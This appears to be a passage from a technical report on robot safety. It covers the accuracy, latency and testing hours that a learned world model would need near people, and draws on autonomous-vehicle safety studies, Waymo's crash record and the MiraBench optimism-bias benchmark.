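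Many errors are harmless, however, such as misjudging the position of a box on the far side of the room. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) account for this in self-driving cars by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where an error would cause a collision. Using recordings of German motorways, they put that probability at about 20%. To have at most one severe collision in a million hours, a car may therefore make about 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe perception misses per hour.

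They then tried the method on an academic lidar detector, which made three severe misses lasting a total of 17 frames in 1.4 hours of recordings. Counting each frame separately and assuming that every missed vehicle was standing still, they calculated a severe collision every 0.4 hours. Counting three events instead of 17 frames would have given one about every 2.3 hours, almost six times as long. Both results are far from the target. They acknowledge that their model doesn't account for how long an error lasts, and they chose the detector only as an illustration.

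### Missed hazards and false alarms

The hazard-rate equation counts only missed hazards. It leaves out false alarms, which usually cost time instead of causing injuries.

Unnecessary stops can still waste a lot of working time. A model that makes ten predictions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If one in 1,000 leads to an unnecessary stop, the robot stops 36 times an hour. At ten seconds per stop, it loses a tenth of its working time. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* reports that most safety improvements have made shared workplaces less efficient, and that lower efficiency makes companies less willing to accept them.

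Designers can usually reduce missed hazards by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. If the robot stops whenever the model predicts that a person will come within one metre, instead of half a metre, it will miss fewer hazards but stop more often for people who are only passing. A robot that never moves would meet any limit on missed hazards alone. A requirement for a world model therefore needs to limit both missed hazards per encounter and false alarms per hour.

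Redundancy can also cause unnecessary stops. Gleirscher and colleagues' train brakes as soon as its three modules disagree, so a false alarm from any one of them stops it. Their hazard rate doesn't include these stops. Pai also leaves false alarms for later work, and says this makes his requirements too optimistic.

A false alarm can also be dangerous. Oboril and colleagues calculate that if a car brakes hard for one second because of an obstacle that isn't there, a vehicle following less than 20 metres behind at 130 km/h could hit it with severe consequences. A humanoid that loses its balance when it stops would create a similar problem. In these cases, the designer has to include false alarms in the hazard rate.

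### How far ahead and how fast

A correct prediction is useful only if it arrives early enough for the robot to stop. In speed and separation monitoring, the minimum distance that the robot has to keep is called the protective separation distance, Sₚ. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the parts of the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

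Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

- Sₕ is how far the person walks before the robot stands still: walking speed × (reaction time + stopping time).
- Sᵣ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake: robot speed × reaction time.
- Sₛ is how far it moves while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, which allows for how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
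- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the system doesn't measure how fast a person is moving, designers use 1.6 metres per second, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). Suppose the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) reports a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.43 seconds for its robot. With steady braking, and the 0.12 metres that *Distributed Virtual Model Control* uses for the last three terms, the distance is

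1.6 × 0.53 + 1 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.43 + 0.12 ≈ 1.28 metres

Now suppose the world model needs an extra 0.5 seconds to compute its forecast. This delay is part of the reaction time, which includes collecting and processing the data, as *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) explains. Meanwhile, the person and the robot keep approaching each other:

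(1.6 + 1) × 0.5 = 1.3 metres

The required distance doubles to about 2.6 metres. If the room is too small for that, the robot has to move more slowly. With the same brakes and the original distance of 1.28 metres, it could move at only about 0.15 metres per second.

Delay increases the required separation distance even more when the arm is fast. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates that an arm moving at 5 metres per second must stay 0.24 metres from a person, before allowing for the intrusion distance and errors in measuring the person's position. The distance is short because the controller reacts in four thousandths of a second and the arm stops in a tenth of a second. An extra half second of delay would add 3.3 metres.

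Under the formula, a quick, rough model may let the robot work closer to people than a slow, precise one. In the example with the slower robot, each extra tenth of a second the model takes adds 26 centimetres to the required distance, the same as an extra 26 centimetres of uncertainty about the person's position. How often the model runs also matters. At five predictions a second, someone who appears just after one image may go undetected for 0.2 seconds, which adds as much as 52 centimetres.

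The same times set the minimum prediction horizon. The robot needs 0.53 seconds to stop after the camera takes the picture, or 1.03 seconds with the slower model. The forecast has to reach at least that far ahead, and further if the robot is meant to steer around the person. The accuracy requirement applies over this whole horizon, so a good score for the first step isn't enough.

RoboJEPA's nine-step rollouts would predict far enough ahead, but its largest version plans too slowly to meet these times. A warning could come sooner than a plan, because a warning might need only one run of the model instead of thousands.

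The separation formula needs no learned forecast, because it already assumes that the person walks straight towards the robot. If a world model only makes the robot stop earlier than the formula requires, that protection remains even when the model misses a hazard. The strict accuracy figures apply mainly when the model lets the robot come closer because it predicts that the person will turn away, since a wrong forecast then removes the protection.

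### How published methods compare

The closest published calculations are for cars, trains and aircraft. They deal mostly with detecting objects that are already there, which is only part of what a world model does. The accuracy they require varies widely.

| Source | Target | Accuracy of the learned part | What they count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oboril and colleagues | One severe collision in 10⁶ hours | At most 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour | Each frame as a new situation |
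| Pai | 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per taxi operation | At most 10% misses per image | Groups of 12 images |
| Gleirscher and colleagues | 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour | 4% misses per channel is enough | Each appearance of an obstacle or degraded image |
| Morikawa and Matsubara | PFH limit for the required SIL | Error probability below L/D | Each time the function has to act |

A 10% error rate is acceptable in Pai's example because the system combines 12 images and the pilots are still the main protection. The train can tolerate 4% because six channels would have to miss the same obstacle. Oboril and colleagues' equation doesn't include a second layer of protection, so their limit is far stricter. These error rates apply to a robot only if the assumptions behind them also hold for that robot.

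All four methods start with a target for the whole system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) lists an existing system, a safety standard, and the views of experts and users as possible sources for this target. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes how to divide the target among components. Engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident, and adjust the permitted failure probability of each component until the probability of an accident is acceptable.

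Developers don't always have such figures. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, one practitioner said that his team had high-level measures of safety and comfort but found it quite hard to write precise specifications for every function. Another warned that a small inaccuracy in the data or calibration can make the whole system fail. If that is right, engineers can't assume a model that narrowly misses its accuracy target is nearly safe enough.

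### Whether one number can serve

One objection to using a single accuracy figure for every robot is that injury severity, robot mass and setting all vary. Stanford Law School similarly says that a warehouse arm, a surgical robot and a self-driving car don't need identical safeguards.

Mass matters most where the robot may touch people. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how designers limit the robot's speed so that a collision doesn't transfer too much energy. If the body part behaves like a spring, the limit is

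v_max = F_max / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/mᵣ + 1/mₕ

F_max is the highest permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and mᵣ and mₕ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. If the body part is much heavier than the arm, an arm with four times the mass is allowed to move only half as fast. The same wrong forecast could therefore lead to a permitted touch from a light arm but an injury from a heavy one.

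We can still set a figure for one robot in one place, although the objection rules out a universal one. The severity of the possible injury affects the target failure rate, the robot's mass affects which mispredictions are dangerous, and the setting affects the number of encounters. With no other protection, a robot that needs PL c and meets one person an hour is allowed to fail in about one encounter in 330,000. A robot that needs PL e and has 600 encounters an hour is allowed to fail in one in 6 billion, which is 18,000 times stricter.

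The factors must also describe the same operating domain. Multiplying an error rate from a quiet laboratory by the number of encounters in a crowded workshop gives a meaningless result. To prevent this, the supplier would have to record who approached the robot during the test, how they moved and what blocked the camera's view. Zou warns that the perception model, the planner and the monitor in one system may also use different definitions of uncertainty or acceptable risk.

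## How much testing would show that the requirement is met

Once a manufacturer has a limit for dangerous failures per hour, it has to show that its robots stay below that limit. The most direct way is to run the robots among people and count the failures. When the limit is very low, the count will often be zero even after months, so engineers need to know how long the robots must run without a failure to support the claim that they meet the limit.

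### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a robot's dangerous failures are independent of each other and occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

Engineers commonly want a test that a robot failing at rate λ would pass only 5% of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives the length of the test:

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

If the robot completes that many hours without a dangerous failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its rate of such failures is below λ. Several identical robots can split the hours.

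| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Corresponding upper limit | Hours without failure | Time for 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | PL b | 300,000 | 19 days |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c | 1 million | 63 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | PL d | 3 million | 188 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | PL e | 30 million | about 5 years |

A robot whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 95% chance of failing the test, and one with a tenth of that rate has a 26% chance. A test that allows one failure has to last about 4.7/λ, or 4.7 million hours for PL d.

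The same rule works for trials. After n trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below about 3/n. After 300 such trials, the limit is 1%. If someone comes within reach of the robot 60 times an hour, as in the earlier example, a 1% failure rate means a dangerous misprediction every 100 minutes on average.

With no other protection, the world model in that example could be allowed to fail in at most one encounter in 60 million, so a test would need 180 million encounters without a failure. Adding an independent protective layer that fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed would reduce the test to 180,000 encounters, or 3,000 hours at the same site. Ten robots working 16 hours a day could finish in 19 days. But if 10% of mispredictions also defeat the second layer, the test grows to about 300,000 hours. Engineers also need separate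 evidence of how often the second layer fails and whether it is independent.

Only test hours with people present count, because the model has nobody to detect in an empty hall. Failures can also go unnoticed. If the model misses a worker who happens to step aside, nobody gets hurt and the robot's own log may look normal. A useful test therefore needs observers or separate sensors to record everyone who comes close to the robot.

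Repeating similar trials adds less evidence than the formula suggests. For example, because RoboJEPA is deterministic, a thousand identical trials provide no more evidence than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses a related case, a nuclear reactor protection system that an assessor is initially 70% confident has no faults. If the tests might be correlated, each success still raises the assessor's confidence that the system fails in at most one demand in 10,000, but that confidence levels off below certainty. A long run of successes could mean either that the system has no faults or that every test exercised the same behaviour.

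### From aircraft to self-driving cars

In 1993, safety engineers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered the claim that the probability of an accident in commercial aviation is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Strigini recalls their argument in a mailing-list message that Jones (2025) quotes in full in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. They argued that the limited flying before certification added almost nothing to whatever confidence engineers already had, and that the engineers' other evidence didn't make the claim plausible either.

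Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year about life-critical software. They added that running several versions of a program side by side doesn't avoid the problem, because experiments can't show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

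This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injury rate. Kalra and Paddock point out that safety gets harder to measure as the cars become safer.

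Jones calls the 400-year figure "just silly" because it assumes such a small fleet. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving one hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but a company would have to put all 100,000 cars on the road before it knew how safe they were, and the public would bear the risk. A robot manufacturer that relies on its customers' operating hours for evidence would have the same problem.

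### Adding confidence from the design process

The zero-failure rule is based only on a system's record in operation, not on anything else engineers know about it. Strigini considers this unrealistic, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that give some confidence in it before it drives. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which Strigini co-wrote, combines that prior confidence with evidence from the road, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

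In Bayesian statistics, an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then updates those probabilities with the results. Few assessors could justify a complete set of such probabilities. The conservative method mainly requires a statement such as "I am 90% confident that this car meets its engineering goal". Many sets of probabilities are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

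If the test has no failures, the least favourable case is simple. Either the system only just meets the engineering goal ε, or its failure rate is only just above the limit p. Solving for the number of failure-free miles n gives approximately

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

where θ is the confidence before the test and c is the confidence the assessor wants afterwards.

Zhao and colleagues set the limit for a self-driving car's death rate at the human rate, and the goal at a hundredth of that. If testers are 90% confident beforehand that the car meets the goal, it must drive 69 million miles without a death to show that it is within the limit, instead of 275 million. If they are only 10% confident, it must drive 476 million.

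The formula can also use hours. For a robot with a limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and a goal of 10⁻⁸, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the robot meets the goal needs about 755,000 hours of testing, or 47 days for 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day. An assessor who starts out 50% confident needs almost 3 million hours, about the same as under the zero-failure rule, and one who is already 95% confident needs no test.

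So the reduction in testing depends almost entirely on whether the prior confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the track record of similar systems, on simulation, and on the verification of safety subsystems. Their example of 90% assumes that the learned driving system has relatively simple backup channels that don't use machine learning, so engineers can check them by established methods. A manufacturer whose only protection is a world model couldn't make that argument. It could do so if the robot also had a conventional scanner that stops the arm, but most of the confidence would then come from the scanner.

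The method keeps the older assumptions that the failure rate stays constant during the test and that one mile is independent of the next. The test can't support any claim stricter than the engineering goal, however many miles the car drives.

When failures occur, the conservative method can require more driving than the classical method. In the researchers' example with 43 deaths, a fleet must drive about 5 billion miles under the classical method to support a claim that its death rate is 20% below the human rate, and 79 billion under the conservative method.

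Modest targets require far less testing. With a goal of one in 10,000 and 90% prior confidence, the formula gives about 830 clean trials, instead of 3,000, to show a failure probability below one in 1,000. One in 1,000 is the limit calculated earlier for a world model with one encounter an hour and an independent layer behind it.

### Waymo's driving record

Waymo's driverless taxis provide a large field record for an embodied AI system among the public. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five American urban areas. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same places:

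- 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which works out at about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58;
- 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, or 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77;
- 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, or 7 compared with 93.

Chance is unlikely to explain the first result. Waymo had three serious crashes, which puts the upper 95% limit on its rate at about 0.03 per million miles, compared with the human rate of 0.21.

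Waymo's record amounts to about 11 million hours at 25 miles per hour, the speed Kalra and Paddock assume. That is more than the 3 million failure-free hours needed to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, but only about a third of the 30 million needed for 10⁻⁷. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because a crash isn't the same as a dangerous failure of a safety function.

#### Checks by other researchers

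Waymo produced these figures itself, but it publishes the data behind them and says that peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the first of those comparisons, which found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. A later one covered 56.7 million miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Companies report scrapes that human drivers wouldn't, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports that companies have to file and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these reportable crashes than human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) also reports 81% fewer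 injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Teoh and colleagues released the study as a preprint before peer review, and they acknowledge that their judgements about the reports are subjective.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) describes critics who object to the comparison with all human drivers. They argue that the human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the difference may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims addresses part of this objection. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall population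 over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars. Waymo took part in that study, and the drivers of those newer cars could still be drunk or distracted. Waymo says there isn't enough data on how far unimpaired people drive to calculate a crash rate for them.

#### What the record can support

The record is good evidence that Waymo's whole service injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do on surface streets in those cities. The published comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

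Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Its 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would show a death rate no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. With one death, it would take about 435 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Even so, 50 million miles without a death can rule out only a rate above 6 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate.

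We also can't work out from the record how often a world model is wrong. A Waymo taxi combines several kinds of sensor with learned software and remote staff who respond to its queries. If the software predicts that a cyclist will wait and the cyclist pulls out, the car may still brake in time or the cyclist may swerve, and there would be no crash report. The world model that Waymo has publicly described generates scenes for simulation, so it affects the crash rate indirectly.

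Applying the figures to a home robot would be even harder to justify. A taxi follows lanes and traffic rules, and it should never touch a pedestrian. A home robot may have to hand someone a cup or help them out of a chair, in a room where a child could be sitting on the floor, and driving on streets doesn't test any of this.

### Why updates and new sites weaken the evidence

Koopman (2025), an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any software update or change in the environment may invalidate earlier experience. For instance, a model retrained to detect kneeling workers might start to miss people carrying boxes, whom the old version detected well.

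Frequent updates can leave too few hours on each version for the zero-failure rule to show much. If 1,000 robots work 16 hours a day and receive a new model every 30 days, each version completes 480,000 hours. If there are no failures in that time, the rule supports a failure rate below about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the band for PL b. With this fleet and update schedule, the manufacturer could not show PL d unless it had grounds for counting hours from earlier versions.

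Two investigations in November 2026 involved fixes that may not have worked. In one, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, is examining a software update that was meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. In Austin, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March. An incident like the one in Austin is dangerous even if nobody gets hurt, but injury statistics don't include it.

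The other case also involved a new operating domain. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025, and on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred it from the state's freeways. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three driverless cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November. Similar incidents had occurred in May, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* says the November ones happened after corrective action. Waymo says nobody was injured and no cars collided. Waymo's record on surface streets couldn't have shown how its cars would handle freeway roadworks.

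Engineers can keep some of the earlier evidence when a car moves to a new city or receives a software update, and Zhao and colleagues calculate how much. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the change doesn't make the car less safe, the car needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million, and if 80% confident, another 170 million.

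The last figure is more than the 69 million miles the car needed originally because the assessor starts with less confidence. The original assessment began with 90% confidence that the car met its engineering goal. For the new city or version, the assessor assumes only an 80% chance that the car is no worse than before.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar method to a car that drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. In the example, difficult conditions fall from 14% of driving scenarios to 9%, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. Even so, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in winter replace only about 120 in summer. The software doesn't change in this example, and the paper leaves updates to future work. If evidence counts for this much less after a move to easier conditions, a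 robot maker can't expect hours in a warehouse to count for much in a family kitchen.

Another approach is to expand the fleet in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. A company first deploys the system on a small enough scale to keep the early risk low. After a period without failures, it revises a conservative estimate of the chance that the next period will also be failure-free, and it expands the fleet as that estimate improves. Robot makers could start with ten machines in one building. A software update would interrupt the process unless they could show that the new version was no worse.

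Waymo mostly combines the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few in each group. Its crash record therefore describes the service over several years rather than the current version. The company uses a separate process to decide whether each new version is ready. That process includes a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough. Waymo later uses the crash record to check whether the process worked.

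### Field data on robots

None of these studies gives an injury rate per hour for humanoids or mobile robots. Calculating one takes both the number of injuries and the hours that robots spent near people. Similarly, the IIHS researchers couldn't calculate crash rates for two other self-driving car companies, Cruise and Zoox, because neither had published enough mileage data, and American law doesn't require them to. The researchers could only count the crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, which were 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox.

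A robot maker would also need to record how often people came within the robot's reach, which software version was running, and any contact or near miss. Otherwise, it might learn only about the worst events. Even on the road, where police and insurers keep records, about a third of injury crashes go unreported.

In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems needed to learn from unexpected failures. This is a supplier's opinion, not a measurement. Koetsier also cautions that a polished demonstration does not show how a robot will behave in the rare, ambiguous situations that determine whether it is safe.

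If 100 home robots each spent four hours a day near people, they would need more than 20 years to complete the required 3 million hours. A fleet of 10,000 could provide enough evidence in 75 days, but only if every robot ran the same software throughout and none had a dangerous failure.

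## How accurately current world models predict physics and the results of actions

Robots have not yet worked enough hours near people for us to measure dangerous failures directly, so most of the evidence about world models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method. The scores are easier to interpret once we know how wrong predictions arise.

### How errors grow during a rollout

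Errors accumulate during a rollout because each step builds on the previous prediction. A standard bound shows how large the total can become. If eₜ is the error after t steps, then

eₜ₊₁ ≤ L × eₜ + ε

Here ε is the largest error the model makes in a single step when it starts from the true state. L describes how strongly the model magnifies a difference in its starting point. If two starting states are 1 millimetre apart, the predictions from them are at most L millimetres apart. Starting with no error and adding up H steps gives

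e_H ≤ ε(Lᴴ − 1) / (L − 1)

For example, with an error of 1 millimetre per step and L = 1.1, the error after 20 steps can reach

1 × (1.1²⁰ − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 57 millimetres

At five steps a second, that is a four-second forecast. If L were 1, the errors would add up to 20 millimetres. If L were 0.9, old errors would fade, and the total would stay below 10 millimetres however long the rollout.

L depends on what is happening in the scene. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl ends up in the same place from many starting points, so L is below 1. Contact raises L above 1. If a gripper closes 2 millimetres too high, it may slip off the rim of a cup and leave the cup on the floor instead of in the air. L is in the hundreds for that step, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

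The bound describes the worst case, and in practice errors in different directions partly cancel out. But ε is the largest error over all situations, which nobody knows for a large neural network. Developers usually report an average error instead.

Slow drift matters less for a protective stop than for a long plan. The robot in the earlier stopping example needed to forecast 0.53 to 1.03 seconds ahead, or three to six steps at five steps a second. With the same values of ε and L, the error stays below 8 millimetres, which is small compared with the 12 centimetres the example allowed for reach and measurement error. Sudden errors, such as a person missing from the prediction, are a greater risk to a stop.

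Models that generate longer videos don't always score worse on quality. In *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) expected longer videos to be worse because errors propagate. Panacea, a driving model that generates eight frames, did score better than Vista, which generates 25, but MagicDriveDiT, which can generate 129, scored highest. The researchers attribute MagicDriveDiT's score to its design and to the extra information it receives about the scene.

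### Why planners pick the model's mistakes

A planner chooses actions that the world model predicts will work well, so it tends to pick actions whose results the model overestimates. The model's average error can therefore be lower than its error on the actions the robot carries out.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 ways of moving a cup, all of which would leave it 5 centimetres from the target. The model's estimate of each distance has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. On average, the action that looks best will appear to leave the cup only 1.8 centimetres away, because the planner selects the estimate with the most favourable error. With ten candidates, the model would underestimate the chosen action's distance by about 1.5 centimetres instead of 3.2, so comparing more actions makes the problem worse.

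The same selection affects rare errors. Suppose a model wrongly predicts a safe, successful result for one candidate action in 10,000. If a planner tries 5,000 candidates, there is a 39% chance that the model makes this error on at least one of them. The robot won't necessarily carry out that action, but it might if the dangerous route is also the shortest. An error rate measured on randomly chosen actions therefore can't be used as the error rate for the actions a planner chooses.

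Training inside a world model can have the same effect. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a vehicle trained in a model that understates the risk of skidding in the rain may learn to drive too fast.

### Hidden objects and missing failures

A model can also lose track of an object that goes out of view, such as a cup when the robot's arm passes in front of it. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing this by having an agent move an object, leave the scene and return to see whether the object is still where the agent left it. Older video models often failed such tests because objects flickered, drifted or disappeared.

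Training data can leave out events as well as objects. Most recordings of robots at work show successful attempts, since developers often discard the failures. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, suggest that a model trained on such data combines what usually happens after a similar picture with what the particular action changes. If nearly every recording of a gripper above an apple ends with the apple in a crate, the usual outcome can outweigh the effect of the action. The model then shows the apple arriving in the crate even when the commanded grip is too weak to lift it.

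The researchers call this tendency optimism bias and define it as the probability that a model predicts success for an action that would fail in reality. In their benchmark, they report failure preservation, which is 100% minus the optimism bias.

With an optimistic model, a planner has no reason to reject a movement that grips a pan of hot oil too weakly.

### MiraBench: predicting that an action will fail

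MiraBench, published in May 2026, tests 12 model configurations at three levels. The first level covers physics, such as whether an object keeps its shape and remains the same object after something hides it. The second covers action following, including whether the predicted video shows the robot completing its task. The third covers optimism bias.

To test for optimism bias, the researchers took recordings of successful robot movements and altered the commands so that the task should fail. They used six kinds of change:

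- a weak grip, with the commands to the hand halved from 40% of the way through the movement;
- an early release while the robot is carrying the object;
- a slip, produced by running the hand's movements ahead of the arm's, so that the hand opens too soon;
- shaking arms during contact;
- a wrist tilted by about 46 degrees;
- an overshoot, with the arm's movements 30% larger as it approaches the object.

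Each of the nine tasks used three of the six. Half the configurations received the altered motor commands. The other half take text as input, so they received a description of the failure, such as a robot trying to pick up an apple with a grip force of only 0.1 newtons.

An automatic judge, the vision-language model InternVL3-78B, compared the video for the altered action with the video for the normal one. It judged whether the object was in roughly the same place or state in both at each of seven moments near the end. If it labeled most of them "same", the world model had ignored the change. The researchers checked their judges against human ratings, using 906 videos and 16,704 individual decisions.

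| Model | Input | Object consistency | Consistency after being hidden | Normal tasks completed | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2B | Motor commands | 21.3% | 58.7% | 14% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 2B | Motor commands | 43.3% | 64.0% | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14B | Motor commands | 38.7% | 79.0% | 18% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 14B | Motor commands | 53.0% | 68.3% | 92% | 12.8% |
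| Cosmos-GR1, 2B | Motor commands | 30.5% | 51.0% | 68% | 17.5% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14B | Motor commands | 30.3% | 53.7% | 54% | 15.4% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14B | Text | 10.3% | 42.3% | 76% | 30.8% |
| Wan 2.1, 14B | Text | 51.7% | 67.3% | 58% | 87.2% |
| Wan 2.2, 5B | Text | 65.2% | 81.4% | 92% | 56.4% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 92.0% | 94.0% | 96% | 56.4% |
| WanX | Text | 77.2% | 87.9% | 70% | 46.2% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 85.7% | 100.0% | 100% | 35.9% |

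(2B means two billion parameters. "GR1" marks models that developers trained further on recordings from the GR-1 humanoid.)

The models that take motor commands, which are closest to what a robot's planner would use, preserved the failure in only 12.8% to 48.7% of cases. The best model of any kind, Wan 2.1, preserved 87.2%. Kling 3.0 Omni completed every normal task but preserved barely a third of the failures, so a high success rate in ordinary conditions is weak evidence of how a model handles a bad action.

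Further training on successful demonstrations raised task completion from 14% to 92% in the smaller DreamDojo model, but failure preservation fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. The larger model was no better at preserving failures. Its task completion rose from 18% to 92%, while failure preservation stayed at 12.8%.

#### How far to trust these scores

The fall for the smaller DreamDojo model may be partly an artefact, because the judge checks for a difference between two videos rather than for a failure. A model that completes only 14% of normal tasks may produce two different videos because both are erratic, and it would then get credit for preserving the failure. The more secure finding is that the extra training made both sizes much better at showing success without making either better at predicting failure.

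Wan 2.1's high score has a similar weakness. In a pilot study, the researchers found that its poor picture quality and physics limited its ability to show a recognisable success. Comparing the two groups is also unfair to the models that take motor commands, because they had to work out the consequence from lists of joint positions, while the text models were told in words that the grip was too weak or the release too early.

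The benchmark also assumes that every altered action would fail in reality. This is plausible when a robot opens its hand in mid-air, but less certain when it grips weakly, since half the usual grip command might still hold a light object. A prediction of success would then be correct.

The sample is also small. The percentages are consistent with about 39 test videos for most models, so 12.8% would be 5 of 39. With so few videos, the true rate could be from about 4% to 27%.

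Finally, the judge makes mistakes. On videos that people had labelled, it was right about optimism bias 87.8% of the time overall, but only 75% for Happy Horse. It detected just a third of that model's optimistic predictions, so Happy Horse's score of 56.4% may make the model look better than it is.

This does not account for the motor-command models' poor results. Even if the judge were wrong in one case out of five, the larger DreamDojo models would still have missed most of the failures.

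### Driving scenes and robot controllers

MiraBench covers only short tabletop tasks. Baraldi and colleagues tested a wider range of systems, but the models date from 2022 to 2025, and newer ones have surpassed many of them.

Five models generated driving scenes and a sixth generated robot scenes. Two automatic judges then scored the results from 1 to 4, where 4 is realistic. The average scores ranged from 2.3 to 2.7, and scores for adherence to traffic rules were as low as 1.9. The faults included a blue car that suddenly emerged from behind a truck, traffic lights floating in the air, and a vehicle that changed direction between two frames.

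A car that suddenly appears in a world model's prediction might only cause unnecessary braking, while one that vanishes could lead a planner to drive into an occupied space. An average consistency score does not distinguish between these errors.

Baraldi and colleagues also tested two robot controllers in simulation, Octo and RT-1-X, which their broad use of the term "world model" includes. Octo moved the correct object in 47.9% of 288 example tasks and put it in the right place in 16%. It completed none of the 75 tasks with new instructions, such as placing an object beside a plate instead of on it. RT-1-X completed 1.7% of its example tasks and 4% of the new ones.

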